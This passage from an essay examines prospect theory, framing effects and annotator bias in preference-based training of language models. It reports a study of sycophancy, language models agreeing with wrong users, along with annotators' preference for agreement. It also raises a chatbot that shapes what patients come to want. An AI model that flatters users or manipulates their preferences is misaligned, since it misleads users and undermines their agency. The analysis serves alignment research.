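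Prospect theory explains why the wording matters. "90% survive" suggests death as the reference point, so the patient counts gains, while "10% die" suggests survival, so the patient counts losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and no probability weights, 90 lives saved have a value of about 52 and 10 lives lost about −17. However, the theory doesn't predict which reference point a sentence will suggest, and KTO's loss can't represent the difference because its reference point, a batch average, is the same for both wordings. KTO and DPO would both still learn to prefer the survival wording because the labels contain that preference, just as they would contain a shared taste for long answers.

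### What people choose and what they experience

Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has when someone chooses, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. When asked which trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

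The distinction helps in judging whether reference dependence is a mistake. If people avoid losses because they overestimate how much losing will hurt, their choices rest on a bad forecast. Deborah Kermer and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who gambled small sums did overestimate how much losing would affect them. But Kahneman and Tversky pointed out in 1984 that a description can also change the experience. Losing money may feel different to someone who thinks of it as the price of insurance. In such cases the reference point is part of what matters to the person, and a developer who removed its effect from the training target would leave that part out.

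The wording may affect how the patient experiences the weeks of waiting, but not the years afterwards. A thumbs-up given seconds after reading can't measure the patient's experience of either period. A developer could ask patients again later, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, note that people's reports of their happiness also depend on context, because they give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about. Experienced utility is therefore a useful idea but not an easy standard to train on.

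### How much annotators reward agreement

One danger of using perceived value as the training target is flattery. Language models often agree with users who are wrong, and a common explanation is that annotators prefer answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

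They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader's judgment of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges in 92% of the 299 responses checked. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

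| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

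These figures are evidence against the simple claim that annotators want flattery. Ties are the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference for agreement involves true claims. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid.

Chatbot Arena fits the older explanation better. Its gap is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and it rises from 7.8 points when stakes are low to 16.3 when they are high. Its voters are real users judging answers to their own messages, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests. People may enjoy agreement more when the opinion is their own, though the datasets also differ in topics and the models compared.

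Even a small bias toward agreement can matter after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response wins 59% of the HH-RLHF pairs, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.35 in the Bradley-Terry model. If a reward model learned this as a general preference for agreement, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by about 35. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives a factor of about 2.7. A reward model that could distinguish valid claims from invalid ones wouldn't have to learn this crude rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the data for validity and reweighting it accordingly before training.

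Factors other than the preference data can also make a model agree with users. In the same study, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

### Correcting for the bias

Economists have used prospect theory in the opposite way from KTO. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) uses the theory to describe how people answer questions about risk, in order to correct those answers before recommending a decision.

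Suppose a patient with a chronic illness would accept an operation only if it had at least a 90% chance of a complete cure, with death as the alternative. Let death have a utility of 0, full health a utility of 1 and the illness a utility of $U$. Taken at face value, the answer means that $U = 0.9$. In prospect theory, however, the patient starts from the illness, so a cure is a gain of $1-U$ and death is a loss of $U$. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the 90% chance gets a weight of 0.71, the 10% chance gets a weight of 0.17, and losses count 2.25 times. If value is otherwise proportional to utility, the patient is indifferent when

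$$0.71\,(1-U) = 2.25 \times 0.17\,U$$

which gives $U = 0.65$. The illness is worse than the patient's answer suggested, because part of the reluctance came from loss aversion and from overweighting a small risk.

A doctor who put the corrected figure into expected utility theory would recommend the operation whenever the chance of a cure was above 65%, and so could recommend a 30% risk of death to someone who had named 10% as the limit. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose such corrections for cases where nobody can go back and help the person reconsider. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancies between two standard ways of measuring utility, one that asks for a probability, as here, and one that asks for a guaranteed outcome as good as a gamble. This is evidence that the corrections remove an effect produced by the questions, but it doesn't prove that the patient would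 want the doctor to act on the result.

Infante and colleagues object to the idea of a true preference beneath the bias. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, although nobody has given a psychological account of how the inner agent reasons. In one of the mug experiments often cited as evidence of loss aversion, owners wanted a median of $7.12 to sell, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The two figures are inconsistent, but the data don't show whether the first is too high or the second too low, so setting loss aversion to zero means assuming that the first is too high.

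Better reasoning might not stop people's choices from depending on context. Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They then suppose that this customer has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. If the customer finds that neither food is better overall, following the inclination to take whatever is in front breaks no rule of reasoning, so the customer's choices would still depend on the display.

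Others have tried to defend correcting people's preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that such correction can be justified by whether preferences are coherent, without claiming that people have an inner rational agent. Thoma (2021) defends an approach by economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that starts from choices rather than hidden preferences. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, however, Sugden maintains that most normative behavioural economics still implicitly relies on the inner rational agent.

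Bernheim and Rangel count a preference between two options only if it survives changes in circumstances that shouldn't matter, and they can discard choices that people made while unable to pay proper attention. Their approach is easy to adapt to annotation. A developer could write each medical answer in both the survival and the mortality wording. If annotators prefer the answer that explains the recovery period under both wordings, the developer trains on that preference. If their preference reverses, the developer draws no conclusion about the content. Ghafouri and colleagues also treat stability under equivalent wordings as one sign of a genuine preference. Testing both wordings requires more annotation and leaves some pairs with no usable label.

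The operation is also an easier case than the mug, because the two wordings give the same odds. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity. We can likewise say that an operation with 90% survival is no safer than one with 10% mortality without a theory of the inner self. This doesn't tell us how much a particular patient values those odds.

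### What behaviour alone can't reveal

Correcting for a bias requires knowing which part of someone's behaviour is bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify it. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can be defined to produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

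At least three descriptions fit the annotator who always approves the survival wording over the mortality wording.

| How the annotator chooses | Worth of "90% survive" | Worth of "10% die" |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the answer worth more | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the survival wording whatever the answers are worth | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the answer worth less | −1 | 0 |

Each description predicts every choice correctly, so collecting more choices doesn't help decide between them. But a developer who wanted to give the annotator what they value would train towards the survival wording under the first description, towards neither wording under the second, and away from the survival wording under the third.

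Choosing the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the annotator's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any row of the table. Any sensible description also has an opposite that is almost as short, made by reversing both the reward and the planner. They argue that a realistic description must be longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. They present this last claim as a conjecture supported by evidence about human judgment, but they prove the results about the odd descriptions for any reasonable programming language.

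Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and their assumptions often agree. In the operation example, a developer might assume that two true statements of the same odds are equally informative, and attribute any difference in approval to the wording. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a broader assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Judgments that people reach after longer thought would then count for more.

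A known bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a robot that watches a driver and tries to infer which of four possible rewards the driver has. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not speed matters much. A short-sighted driver also merges between them, but swings off the road to overtake if speed matters a great deal. Before watching, the robot has a log loss of 1.386, the score for guessing among four equally likely options. Watching the far-sighted driver reduces this only to 1.383, while watching the short-sighted one reduces it to 0.690, provided the robot knows that the driver is short-sighted.

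Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. Seven had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was based on prospect theory, with a simulated person who perceived gains and losses through a loss-averse curve. This result does not support the idea that loss aversion is especially informative, although their version used a logarithmic curve and left out probability weighting.

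Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as random noise could leave a robot worse off than ignoring the human's behaviour altogether. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often much better. This favours an approximate model of bias over the usual assumption of noisy rationality, but only if the developer can tell which bias is present. Chan and colleagues knew because they had programmed the bias, whereas developers working with real annotators need evidence beyond the labels, such as experiments in which the right answer is known in advance.

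### Whether preferences should be the target

Both uses of prospect theory aim at a person's preferences, either raw or corrected. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this aim, in both RLHF and DPO, to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, because people construct them from reasons and values that the choice doesn't record. One annotator may prefer the survival wording because it is kind and another because it is clear. Those reasons would lead them to prefer different answers for a patient whose prognosis is bad.

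They add that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure country without political freedom may find neither option better without finding them equal. A single reward can't represent this. Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system meant to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. A chatbot that always gave the comforting figure might teach patients to expect comfort, and would then satisfy them better and better.

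Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to train AI systems to meet standards suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate. For a general assistant, the standard would be that of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and doesn't manipulate. They argue that RLHF already does something like this, although it isn't described that way. When developers ask annotators which response is more helpful or truthful, the annotators judge outputs against a standard rather than report what they want for themselves.

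A defender of preferences can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves allow that a single reward suits narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as planning a trip, and that preferences remain useful as data about the standard. Most annotation tasks are narrow in this way. The defender's stronger reply is that a standard still depends on human judgment. Somebody must write it, and the people who negotiate it are as open to framing as annotators are. A developer who writes it alone replaces everyone else's biases with their own. For matters of taste, such as whether an answer should be brief or chatty, people's preferences may be the fairest guide available.

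The reply is weaker when facts can settle part of the question. For example, a standard for medical advice could require an answer to say that 90 out of 100 patients survive and 10 die, even if annotators would rather read only the survival figure. The developer can then ask annotators whether each answer gives both figures, and the wording is much less likely to sway their judgment on that question.
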